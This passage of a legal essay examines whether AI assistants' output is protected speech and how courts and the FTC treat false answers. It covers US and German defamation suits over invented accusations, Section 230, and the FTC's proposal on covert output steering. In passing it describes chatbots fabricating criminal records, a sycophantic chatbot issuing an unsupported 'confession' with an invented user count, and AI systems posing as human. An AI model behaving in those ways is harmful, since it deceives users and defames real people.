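ICLE draws on older cases about search engines. In *Search King v. Google* (2003), a federal court in Oklahoma held that search rankings are opinions about how significant each website is. In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), the plaintiffs accused a Chinese search engine of censoring pro-democracy speech in its results. A New York court refused to apply a state law on public accommodations because doing so would have overridden the company's editorial discretion.

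Both cases protect choices about what to show, and a ranking cannot be false the way a date can. An assistant writes the sentence itself. If its provider's policy is to be accurate, then stating a wrong dose is a failure to carry out that policy, not an exercise of editorial judgment. Barthold replies that an author need not choose every detail. Jackson Pollock did not know where each drop of paint would land, and in *Hurley* (1995) the Supreme Court protected the organisers of a Boston parade who let groups march without editing their messages. That is a good reason to treat an assistant's output as expression, but it does not make the provider immune, since newspapers are fully protected speakers and are still liable for some false statements.

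The editorial argument is strongest when a provider steers its model's answers on disputed questions. A provider that trains its model to stress historical injustices makes the kind of viewpoint choice that *Moody* protects, yet the FTC's proposal gives a nearly identical example of deception. The justices ruled out regulation meant to balance the views on offer, but EPIC's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* notes that they left room to regulate such choices for other reasons, such as promoting competition or consumer choice.

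### Users as listeners

The other form of the objection is that a rule on assistants restricts what people may read. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court relied on the addressee's rights when it struck down a law under which the Post Office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. Barthold infers that Americans who may receive a foreign government's propaganda may also receive a machine's answers. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson also consider users' rights a more important ground of protection than the companies' rights.

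A government might reply that it regulates only the provider and that people remain free to read whatever the provider still offers. Barthold answers with *Smith v. California* (1959), in which Los Angeles had convicted a bookseller for possessing an obscene book. The Supreme Court held that a seller responsible for the contents of every book would stock fewer of them, which would limit what the public could read.

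*How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, by the American free speech organisation FIRE, cites a tracker of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. Unlike a newspaper, which can read every sentence before it prints, a developer cannot review every answer in advance. FIRE therefore expects developers to respond to liability by blocking whole subjects, starting with the most useful, such as how to identify a cavity or which chemicals clean a bathroom.

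*Smith* is a strong precedent against a duty of truth, which would make a provider liable for errors it could not have known about. It is weaker against a duty of reasonable care, because the Court objected to holding the bookseller responsible for books he might never have read. FIRE's practical worry applies to both duties, since a cautious company avoids subjects that might lead to a lawsuit even if it expects to win.

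*Conversational AI and Human-Centered First Amendment* (Cheong, 2026) also starts from the listener but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Cheong would base an institution's freedom on its relationship with its public. Institutions built around a conviction, presumably including a church with its own chatbot, could be as one-sided as they liked. She argues that most AI providers manage conversation without a particular viewpoint, and that rules on transparency and harm reduction do not burden their expression. In an earlier talk, described in Princeton CITP's *Balancing Free Speech & Safety* (2025), she argued that users have a right to a flow of information free from content that distorts their thinking.

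Barthold fears that the state will manipulate listeners, while Cheong fears that companies will. American constitutional law supports Barthold's concern in one respect, because the First Amendment restrains only the government, so a user cannot invoke it against OpenAI. At most, the user's interest in truthful answers gives a legislature a reason to act and a court a reason to uphold the resulting law. That interest is strong in case B, since a wrong dose has no value to the father. In case D, the student benefits from access to many accounts of the famine and would lose it if an official imposed an approved version.

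### Whether the output is speech at all

All this assumes that an assistant's answers are somebody's protected speech. *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (Salib, 2024) argues that they are not. Salib reasons that developers build a model to be able to express almost anything, including ideas they have never considered and opinions they reject, so its answers are no more their speech than a child's words are her parents'. The answers are not the users' speech either, because users ask questions to learn something new. He also argues that the model has no speech rights of its own, because the Constitution protects only human speakers, and that a company's speech rights derive from those of the people in it.

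Salib still leaves listeners some protection. He relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which American academics wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist whom the government had kept out of the country. The Court held that the government needed only a legitimate and genuine reason to exclude him. A law against false answers would easily meet that standard, provided officials judged factual accuracy and not opinion. Even Salib doubts that *Kleindienst* would justify suppressing a particular viewpoint.

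Much therefore depends on whether a court sees an assistant's answer as more like the Belgian Marxist's visit or the mailed propaganda in *Lamont*. The propaganda is the closer match, because Congress has unusual power over who enters the country and the academics could still read the Marxist's books, while someone whose assistant may not answer a question gets no answer from it.

Judges have begun to consider the question. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway drew on this in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by the mother of a 14-year-old who killed himself after talking to a chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character. According to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free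 Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, Conway let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech, but declined at that early stage to hold that the output was speech. The case later settled, so no higher court reviewed her view. Meanwhile, a Georgia state court had suggested that a chatbot's output could be expressive, according to Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?*.

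Barthold complains that judges have treated questions Barrett merely raised as answers. He names two further decisions from 2025, both about social media. The trend continued in 2026. On August 5, Judge Edward Davila refused to block a California law that restricts personalised feeds for children. Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* reports that he compared such feeds to a mirror of the user's interests and held that they carried the speech of users, not of the platforms. In June, a California state judge had upheld a jury verdict against Meta and YouTube for harming a child. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, the judge reasoned that *Moody* concerned content, not the design of the apps.

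Neither 2026 ruling fits assistants well. A personalised answer may mirror its user's opinions, especially if the assistant is sycophantic, but a wrong dose doesn't reflect anything the father wanted. Design is also harder to separate from content. A provider makes a design choice when it omits a check on children's medicine, but that choice can injure a child only through what the assistant tells the father.

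The companies reject the design approach entirely. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which faces suits in Florida over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, has told the court that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product. One widow, who says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, replies that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). In late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended suits as well. The label "product" probably decides little, because books and films are products too, as Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out. The deciding question is whether a law regulates the thing sold or the ideas in it.

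Salib's position also conflicts with that of Evans and colleagues, although both favour strict rules for machines. Salib relies partly on developers' inability to specify or predict what a model will say, while Evans and colleagues hope that developers will learn to guarantee truthful statements. If developers succeed, they will have more control over the output and a stronger claim that it expresses their choices. Cheong criticises tests based on such control because they would change the scope of a constitutional right with each advance in engineering. Mwafulirwa (2026), in *A Free Speech Dilemma*, accepts such changes and would have courts examine how much of the training data people wrote and how far prompts shape the results. He finds that the link between people and the output of current chatbots remains unbroken.

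### Which duties would survive

A legislature that acts before the Supreme Court decides how far the First Amendment protects AI outputs needs to know how each duty would fare under each possible answer. If outputs are fully protected, a law aimed at a chatbot's message faces strict scrutiny, which laws rarely survive, as AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* notes. If outputs are only partly protected, as a tool that helps people speak and learn, Salib would apply intermediate scrutiny, the milder test that Breyer used in *Alvarez*. If they are unprotected, a legitimate reason is enough. The table gives the predicted results for the five candidate duties.

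| Duty | Fully protected | Partly protected | Unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Fails | Probably fails, since users would lose too many good answers | Stands for plain facts |
| Honesty | Stands only against lies that cause specific harm | Probably stands for plain facts | Stands |
| Non-deception | Stands for advertising and similar commercial claims | Probably stands by intent; doubtful by effect | Stands unless it favours a viewpoint |
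| No negligent falsehoods | Fails without proof of injury | May stand for easily checked facts | Stands for plain facts |
| Reasonable care | Best chance as a claim for proven injury | Probably stands | Stands |

Barthold would object to the entry for reasonable care under full protection, because he thinks a duty of care over speech is a duty to censor. His objection is fair against a statute that lists subjects an assistant must handle carefully. It has less force against an ordinary negligence claim by the father in case B, who would have to prove a breach and an injury, as a patient does in a malpractice suit.

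Whether AI output is protected speech matters most for the rule against negligent falsehoods. In the table, that rule fails if the output is protected and stands if it is not. Protection hardly matters in case A, because the shop's false refund rule is commercial speech whether a person or an AI wrote it. It also matters little in case D. Even if AI output is unprotected, a law requiring assistants to give a particular account of a famine would favour a viewpoint and deny the student access to other accounts.

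A California law will test part of this. From July 2027, it bars companion chatbots from claiming to be human to users who seem to be minors, and from giving them "excessive praise or flattery". FIRE's *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem* objects that officials will have to decide how much praise is excessive. The objection is persuasive for flattery but not for the claim to be human, which is a plain falsehood about the product itself and doesn't require officials to judge matters of degree. A duty not to deceive that covered only what an assistant says about itself would have a good chance under any of the three answers.

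### Speech that the user commissions

When people ask an assistant to write something for them, the user has the strongest claim to be the speaker. EFF argues that chatbot output often reflects the user's instructions and so carries human expression. According to the ACLU, federal courts in California (*Kohls v. Bonta*, 2025) and Hawaii (*Babylon Bee v. Lopez*, 2026) have protected political speech that people made with AI.

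A novel is the easy case because the author and her readers both know that a dragon in the story is invented. Neither she nor the assistant should have a legal duty to be truthful there.

An assistant writing a debate brief should be free to argue one side, because the user asked for that. But if it invents a statistic to support its argument, it deceives the user, who expects the numbers to be real and will repeat them to an audience. The assistant should therefore owe the user accuracy in what it presents as fact, but not a balanced argument.

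A user who publishes a ghostwritten post is subject to the laws on fraud and defamation as if he had written it himself. Suppose Alvarez had asked an assistant to draft a speech claiming that he had received the Medal of Honor. The assistant would not have deceived him, since he knew he had no medal. A law forbidding the assistant to write that claim would restrict Alvarez's own speech, and would need a justification close to the one that the Stolen Valor Act lacked. The provider could still choose to refuse such requests, a freedom that *Moody* protects. A legislature can punish a user who publishes a fake notice with the wrong voting date to mislead voters. It would also have a stronger case for requiring assistants to refuse to write the notice, because such speech has little protection whoever writes it.

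This division works only if the user reads the text. Someone who lets an assistant reply on its own to strangers from his account has not approved any of the replies, and the strangers are dealing with the assistant directly. He is a deployer, much as Air Canada was, and should bear a deployer's duties.

A stricter standard for machines also gives people a reason to pass off an assistant's words as their own. Evans and colleagues recognise that AI systems could escape the rules by posing as human online. They suggest banning such impersonation and certifying truthful systems, so that readers who need a reliable answer can look for the certificate. The ban would be hard to enforce against anonymous accounts. Certification is more practical because honest providers have good reason to display the certificate, but it does not help readers who don't think to look for it.

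## False statements about named people in the courts

Since 2025, American and German judges have applied defamation law to false answers from several AI assistants. Their rulings are the closest thing to a test of a wider legal duty to be truthful, because the judges had to decide whose statement an answer was and whether a warning excused a false one.

### What a claimant must prove

A defamation claimant has to show that someone made a false statement of fact about her, that a third person received it, that it would damage her reputation, and usually that the speaker was at fault. A man who asks a chatbot about himself and reads that he is a murderer therefore has no claim unless somebody else gets the same answer.

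In the United States, the degree of fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who is suing. In 1960 the *New York Times* printed an advertisement by supporters of Martin Luther King that contained small errors about the police in Montgomery, Alabama. L.B. Sullivan, the city commissioner who oversaw the police, won $500,000 from an Alabama jury. The Supreme Court overturned the award in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). It reasoned that people inevitably make mistakes in free debate, and that critics who had to guarantee every fact would stop criticising officials. An official now has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Lawyers call this standard "actual malice", though it does not require spite.

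The Court later applied the same rule to public figures, because they have usually sought attention and can answer their critics in the press. States may let private people win by proving carelessness.

This reasoning only partly applies to AI assistants. A chatbot that invents a criminal record is not criticising anyone, and a public figure cannot respond to an accusation made in a private chat. But a provider that feared a lawsuit over every error might stop its assistant from discussing politicians at all, which is close to the silence the Court wanted to prevent.

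### A journalist who did not believe the answer

*Walters v. OpenAI* produced the first thoroughly reasoned American decision on defamation by AI. Frederick Riehl, a journalist for the website AmmoLand.com, used ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a lawsuit against the attorney general of Washington state. ChatGPT falsely stated that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights campaigner, of fraud and embezzlement, and Walters sued.

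In May 2025 a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) explains that the judge considered what a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have concluded. ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it could be wrong, and according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), he admitted that he had not believed its answer.

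The judge also found that OpenAI had not been careless. According to Mondaq, the company's expert testified that it led the industry in trying to reduce such errors, and Walters did not rebut that testimony. Walters did not prove actual malice either. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* reports that OpenAI's efforts and warnings ruled out a finding of recklessness. American courts often presume that some accusations cause harm, but Walters testified that this one did not harm him, and Riehl never published it.

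OpenAI would probably have won under almost any rule, because the reader was sceptical and the claimant was unharmed. The reasoning about warnings matters more, because every major assistant carries a warning. If a general warning always stopped a reasonable reader from taking an answer as fact, no assistant with such a warning could ever defame anyone. The law professor Eugene Volokh, quoted in UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025), has a good reply. Even if users trust AI no more than gossip, he writes, the law recognises that gossip can do great damage and lets its victims sue.

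The finding on carelessness is also open to question. A company can lead its industry and still do too little if the whole industry does too little. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat company responsible for having no working radio to receive storm warnings, although most tugs then had none. A claimant with his own expert might persuade a court to take the same view of an assistant that accuses people of crimes without checking a source.

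### Starbuck's complaints to Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, complained repeatedly before he sued Google. In December 2023 he learned that Bard, then Google's chatbot, was linking him to a white supremacist, and he complained on X, tagging the company's chief executive. A Google employee tried to help, but told him in February 2024 that she had failed and had resigned. In July and August 2025 he wrote to Google's legal department. He then sued over 22 statements that he says Google's assistants made between August 14 and October 17, 2025. They included accusations of rape and claims that he had been convicted of assault and had shot a man in the leg. Starbuck says they were all invented, and Google does not argue that any were true.

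A Google spokesman told Bloomberg Law that most of the claims stemmed from Bard's hallucinations, which the company had already addressed. The dates in the complaint do not fit that account well, because Google had merged Bard into its newer assistant, Gemini, about 18 months before the first of the 22 statements.

On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). At this stage a Delaware court accepts the claimant's allegations and asks only whether he could possibly win, so the ruling is much weaker evidence about liability than the Georgia judgment. Google had also assumed, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory. Adams left the effect of Google's warnings for later because nobody had yet shown which warnings the readers saw. She did reject Google's argument, taken from the Georgia case, that a claimant must show that the person who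 received the statement believed it, because Delaware law doesn't require this.

Starbuck's most unusual evidence came from the chatbot. He alleges that it told him it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, and that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Google pointed out that he wanted the court to believe the chatbot on these points and disbelieve it on almost everything else. Adams replied that she could not yet rule out that the system tracked its users, understood its own design and reported accurately on both.

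That was a reasonable reading of a very permissive rule, but the chatbot's confession is poor evidence. A model can produce an exact number without drawing on any records, as DeepSeek-V3's invented birthdays showed. A sycophantic assistant may also confirm whatever its users suspect. If a jury could treat such answers as proof of what Google's staff knew, any claimant could produce that proof by asking leading questions. Google's logs and training records would be far better evidence, and Starbuck can now seek them.

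China's Hangzhou Internet Court gave much less weight to a chatbot's words about its maker in a case reported in January 2026. The chatbot had given a user wrong information about a university, then promised him 100,000 yuan if the answer proved wrong. The court held that the promise did not bind the company. It also rejected the claim over the wrong answer, because the user had to prove fault and the company had warned him and taken reasonable steps to improve accuracy. A promise differs from an admission, but both cases depend on whether a company is responsible for text that none of its staff wrote or approved.

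### What a complaint proves

Starbuck's letters are better evidence than the confession. In the Georgia case, Walters could not show that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing that the answer Riehl received would probably be false. Someone who has told the provider about a particular falsehood can show that the provider had a way of knowing. Volokh argues that a company could be liable even under the actual malice rule if it learns that its system keeps repeating a specific falsehood and does not take prompt and reasonable steps to stop it.

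Under American law, a claimant must still prove that the people responsible for a publication knew or suspected it was false. Google objected that Starbuck had complained to its lawyers instead of its engineers. Adams answered that managing an AI system is a team effort, so the legal department might be among those responsible. If higher courts disagreed, a company could protect itself by keeping complaints away from its engineers.

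Notice is less useful when an assistant invents a new falsehood each time. A newspaper that learns a story is false knows what not to reprint. But if Starbuck's letters corrected a false claim that he had joined the riot at the Capitol on January 6, 2021, Google could not have learned from them that its assistants would later claim he had shot someone. The letters did give Google notice that its assistants were unreliable about him in general. Google could have responded by making them consult sources before answering questions about him or decline to discuss accusations against him. A court will have to decide whether ignoring that general notice is reckless.

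A federal court in Illinois has considered similar allegations. James Keene, a writer and television producer, served 17 months for a marijuana offence, and his time in prison beside a suspected serial killer inspired the series *Black Bird*. According to World Journal's *男遭谷歌AI稱殺害3女 法院准告誹謗*, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, stated that he had killed three women and was serving a life sentence. He says he warned Google several times and that the claim stayed up for at least two months. On September 14, 2026, the court accepted two of Google's grounds for dismissal, rejected two others, and let Keene amend his complaint. He is seeking at least $250 million.

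### A private company with lost contracts

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, probably has the strongest American case. It alleges that Google's AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it. *Lawsuit Tests Defamation Law's Application to AI Hallucinations*, in Today's General Counsel, notes that the pages the Overview cited discussed lawsuits against other solar companies, not Wolf River. As a private company, Wolf River need only prove that Google was negligent.

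Wolf River also claims specific losses. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes a customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract in March 2025 because of what Google had published, even after the chief executive told him it was false. Wolf River estimates its total damages at $110 million to $210 million, which will be much harder to prove than the loss of the single contract.

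No court has yet ruled on whether Google was negligent. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to a Minnesota state court because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it to federal court. Google received a letter on March 14, 2025, claiming $24.7 million in damages, but did not move the case until June 9.

Similar suits are still rare. By June 2026, Volokh had counted nine in American courts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) explains that the latest two allege exaggeration rather than outright invention. The claimants say an AI summary overstated accusations in real documents, a complaint people often make about newspapers.

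### Why Section 230 probably does not apply

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents American courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. American internet companies therefore seldom face defamation suits over what their users write. If a man falsely calls his neighbour a thief on Facebook, the neighbour can sue him but not Facebook.

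Volokh argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* that Section 230 does not protect a model's own words. The statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it, so an AI company whose system produces an accusation found in none of its source texts has helped to create that accusation. He adds that when the statute protects a platform from liability for a user's post, the victim can still sue the person who wrote it. If the statute also covered a model's inventions, the victim could sue nobody.

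His argument is persuasive for invented accusations. In *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*, Volokh discusses a review of his work by Goldberg, a tort scholar who agrees that AI companies are substantially more exposed to liability than traditional platforms. Google did not include Section 230 among its three grounds for dismissing Starbuck's suit. The harder cases are answers that mix a model's words with other people's. If an assistant accurately quotes a defamatory web page, the provider can plausibly say that somebody else supplied the information. But if the assistant changes "investigated" to "convicted", it has added the false part itself.

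### The German injunctions

German courts have gone further than American ones. In August 2025, xAI's chatbot, Grok, replied to a user on X with a list of organisations that it described as heavily dependent on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaigning association, which denied receiving any state money. The Hamburg Regional Court prohibited xAI from repeating the claim (LG Hamburg, 2025). It held that xAI had adopted Grok's statements as its own by presenting them on its account. It also reasoned that users would not discount the statements for being machine-written, but would give them special weight because Grok described them as based on facts.

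The Munich Regional Court (LG München I, 2026) gave fuller reasons when it ruled against Google on May 28, 2026. Two related publishing companies had found that when someone typed the name of their online shop into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and accused them of dubious practices, such as trapping customers in subscriptions. Its main source, a law firm's warning about other companies, did not mention the publishers.

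Google argued that it was only displaying what other websites contained. Germany's highest civil court has held that a search engine need not check the pages it lists and must act only after someone tells it of an obvious violation. The Munich judges refused to extend that protection to AI Overviews because the Overview was Google's own statement, with its own wording and structure and claims that none of the linked pages made. Google could also check a summary against the linked pages without contacting the people who wrote them. And AI summaries, unlike search engines, are not necessary for using the internet.

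The judges also reasoned that if Google were not responsible, the publishers would have had no remedy unless the falsehood was obvious at first sight. The publishers could not sue the law firm, because it had never accused them. Volokh makes the same point about Section 230, and it is the strongest argument for treating an invented claim as the provider's own.

Google announced an appeal but then settled, according to Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, so no higher court has reviewed the ruling. On September 24, 2026, the Regional Court of Aachen followed it in a case about a doctor who had left his post as chief physician. People who asked Google's AI Mode why he had left read about a serious criminal allegation and court proceedings. The proceedings were real but concerned another former professor. The doctor had explained the mistake to Google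 in August, and Google had replied that it would do nothing. The court issued its order without first hearing Google, which can still challenge it.

A Berlin court took another view on June 1, 2026, after a perfume company objected that AI Overviews named its brands beside links to cheaper imitations. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, reports that the judges did not treat the summaries as Google's own commercial communication, because users understand them as compilations of other websites' content. The firm prefers this approach and warns that the Munich one could make providers too restrictive. The rulings conflict more in their reasoning than in their results, since the Berlin summary accurately repeated its sources, while those in Munich and Aachen made connections that no source had made.

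### Warnings, links and complaints compared

The table compares the rulings that say most about a provider's possible excuses.

| Case | Warning that answers may be wrong | Links to sources | Complaint from the victim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters, Georgia | Helped defeat the claim | Not an issue | Not an issue | Judgment for OpenAI |
| Starbuck, Delaware | Left for later | Invented sources may support the claim | May show knowledge | Case continues |
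| Campact, Hamburg | Users still took the post as fact | Not discussed | Not discussed | Injunction against xAI |
| Publishers, Munich | Users' general caution was no excuse | No excuse | Google should have checked | Injunction, then settlement |

Google told the Munich court that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court compared the Overview to a newspaper's front page. German publishers are responsible for a false headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the headline. The judges added that an Overview would lose much of its value if users had to check every link, and that this one gave no hint that it might be unreliable. A specific warning beside the accusation might therefore carry more weight than a general one, which fits the evidence that well-placed expressions of doubt change how people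 use an answer.

The Georgia and Munich cases differ partly because the claimants wanted different things. Walters wanted damages, so he had to prove fault. The publishers wanted Google to stop repeating the false statements, and German courts can grant such an order without proof of fault, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each later breach. It costs a company much less to stop repeating a falsehood than to pay for every past error, so a court can reasonably require less proof before ordering it to stop. Volokh expects that a temporary injunction would be harder to get in America.

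The Munich court also gave the provider a manageable task. Once the publishers complained, Google had to compare the summary with the pages it cited, but it did not have to investigate the publishers' business. A similar check would probably have caught the claim about Wolf River. It would not catch a summary that accurately repeats a false source, and it would not help when an assistant answers from its training without sources.

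Complaints can also suppress true information. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an early case on Section 230, a federal appeals court feared that companies would delete whatever anyone complained about, because they risk a lawsuit only if they keep the post. The same incentive applies to AI summaries. In Munich, Google presented many negative customer reviews of the publishers, but the judges held that anonymous reviews did not prove the accusations true, and German law put the burden of proof on Google for damaging claims. A business with genuinely unhappy customers could use that rule to remove complaints about it from AI summaries, although the reviews themselves would stay online. American law reduces this danger because the claimant usually has to prove that the statement is false.

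### Falsehoods that name nobody

All these suits depend on an identifiable victim. The wrong registration deadline in case C accuses nobody, so no voter can sue for defamation. Like the reply in case C, Grok's post about Campact was a public answer to a stranger on a social network. If it had misstated an election date instead of an association's funding, the Hamburg court would have had no claimant.

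A defamation claim over the one-sided famine history in case D has even less chance of succeeding. American and English law do not allow defamation claims on behalf of the dead, and such a history is mostly about dead people. A living former minister could sue over a false sentence about his own conduct, but not over the choice of which historians to follow. Courts also generally reject claims by individuals over statements about a large group they belong to, so an assistant could falsely accuse a whole profession or nationality without defaming any of its members.

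Claimants in these cases know the truth about themselves, which makes the judges' work easier. Wolf River knows whether the attorney general has sued it, just as the shop in case A knows its own returns rule. The voting deadline is just as easy to establish from a published statute, but a false statement about it has no remedy because nobody has a personal claim to bring. A legislature could change that by letting an election office or a regulator act instead. The famine has no claimant either, but creating one would not help a court determine which account was true.

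## Who would decide what is true

A truth duty that covered the famine history in case D would need somebody with the authority to choose between historians. Many opponents of such a duty worry more about that person than about the cost. They argue that any duty to be truthful needs a judge of truth, and that whoever holds power will eventually try to control the judge. That control would let them influence what hundreds of millions of people hear from their assistants, which opponents consider worse than the errors the duty would prevent.

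Evans and colleagues support truthfulness standards but share this fear. They warned in 2021 that political interests could capture the bodies that evaluate AI systems and use those bodies for censorship and propaganda. The danger was hypothetical then, but in July 2026 the FTC proposed, on a president's instructions, to police the "suppression of accuracy" in AI. That proposal is now the best test case for the argument.

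### Two executive orders

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It bars federal agencies from buying AI models that sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas. Trump's example was a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in the pictures it generated. As Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out, the order also lists ideas the administration objects to, including critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. The three groups accept that the order may be lawful as a purchasing rule, since a government can generally choose which speech it adopts.

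Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, shifted the focus from AI that the government buys to AI that companies sell. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the order required the FTC to explain how Section 5 would override state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models". The order named Colorado's AI Act as a law that might force models to produce false results.

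The FTC released its proposal on July 1, 2026, well after the order's deadline. The commissioners approved it 2–0, and the public had until July 31 to comment. In a press release, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the comments would help the agency write a final policy that advanced Trump's goal of American "global dominance" in AI.

The FTC had not issued a final version of its proposed statement by late November. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem* reported after the comment period that the agency had given no date for one, and on November 29 Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) still described the statement as proposed. A final statement would tell companies how the FTC reads Section 5, but it would not bind anyone, and a court would still have to agree with that reading. However, a company that expects an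 investigation may change its assistant long before a judge considers the question.

### From advertising to deception

The FTC argues that AI companies have advertised their systems, explicitly and implicitly, as aiming for the best output possible within the limits of technology and resources. According to PPC Land, the agency cites Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The FTC adds that people have learned to trust assistants on health, money and schoolwork, and infers that they reasonably expect accuracy unless a company tells them otherwise.

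The FTC reasons that a company misleads its users if it secretly trains a system to pursue another aim. The practice meets the 1983 deception test because users would care about the difference. The company's motive does not matter. National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026) lists promoting an ideology, avoiding controversial topics and trying to limit legal exposure as possible motives. The FTC also considers it enough to mislead a "significant minority" of consumers.

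The FTC's argument is weak where it infers what customers expect from what companies advertise. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF object that the agency cites no survey or complaint data, although it requires companies to have evidence for their claims. They add that Anthropic and xAI did not make the same promise. A system trained to be "safe" will sometimes withhold a true answer, and a customer who chose it for its safety has not been deceived. Free-market critics reach a similar conclusion. Sayyed (2026), a former head of the FTC's policy planning office, argues that this theory of implied promises departs from the agency's 1983 statement on deception.

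The reasoning is sounder when a company makes a specific promise. Mint's *'Everyone should be deeply suspicious'* (2026) gives the example of a company that promises neutrality but deliberately steers its chatbot towards liberal views. The FTC could prove that case from the company's documents without deciding whether those views were correct.

### What the proposal leaves out, and what it covers

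Hallucinations caused by technical limits fall outside the policy, although a company could still deceive people by understating how often they occur. The exemption is sensible, and Sayyed wants the FTC to keep and expand it. But it also means that the policy doesn't cover most inaccuracy. It would not help the father in case B unless the provider had misrepresented its error rate or deliberately skewed its medical answers.

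The exemption also makes proof difficult for the FTC. As PYMNTS notes, assistants already answer the same question differently at different times, and the agency has no test for separating an honest mistake from a deliberate falsehood. Investigators would need training records, hidden instructions and staff messages, though this evidence would at least concern the company rather than history or politics.

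The FTC's main example is harder to handle. It is a developer who secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions in order to correct "historical injustices" in the facts. If a student asks who signed the Declaration of Independence and the model adds a woman to the list, anyone can check the list against the document. But if she asks who mattered most in the American Revolution, and the developer has trained the model to mention women and enslaved people more often than older textbooks did, there is no accurate list to distort. The FTC's wording covers only factual questions, but an official who regarded the older textbooks as the plain facts could easily apply it to both answers.

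The theory applies whichever viewpoint a model favours, so a developer who secretly trained a model to play down slavery would deceive its users just as much. But the FTC chose examples that point in one direction, which Public Knowledge and its co-signers treat as evidence that the policy disfavours a viewpoint. The orders behind the proposal support their reading. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), which eight other civil and human rights organisations signed, also asks the FTC to withdraw the statement.

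A company can escape liability by disclosing its aim. The notice would have to make clear that the system is not designed to give the best possible answer, and be more prominent and persistent the further the system departs from what users expect. The FTC would not accept a sentence in the terms of service, or a single notice that is later reduced to fine print.

Few companies could write such a notice without condemning their own product. A provider that trains its assistant to be fair or cautious usually believes this makes its answers better. The ACLU's *AI Policy Statement; Matter No. P264200* (2026) argues that the open-ended standard would let the FTC police editorial decisions, and that courts have repeatedly struck down laws forcing platforms to state their views on contested topics. The FTC would probably reply, as Arnold & Porter expects, that it is only correcting misleading commercial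 statements.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF propose requiring companies to disclose facts instead, such as the sources of their training data or the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its assistant. The system prompt already exists, so publishing it does not require a company to characterise its own values. The groups cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some openness about system prompts. Trump's July 2025 order lets federal suppliers use this method. Publishing the prompt would expose a shop that had written a false returns rule into it, but not a developer that had steered its assistant through training, by choosing the documents or the human raters, because the prompt would not show that.

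### Colorado's law

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 made companies responsible for guarding against discrimination by automated systems in areas such as jobs, housing and loans. Suppose that, under such a law, a bank buys a system that predicts which applicants will repay a loan. The developer fears liability if the predictions put one ethnic group at a disadvantage, so it adjusts them without telling the bank, which wrongly believes it has the most accurate predictions available. The FTC argues that the developer has deceived the bank, that obeying state law is no defence, and that a state law requiring deception must give way to Section 5.

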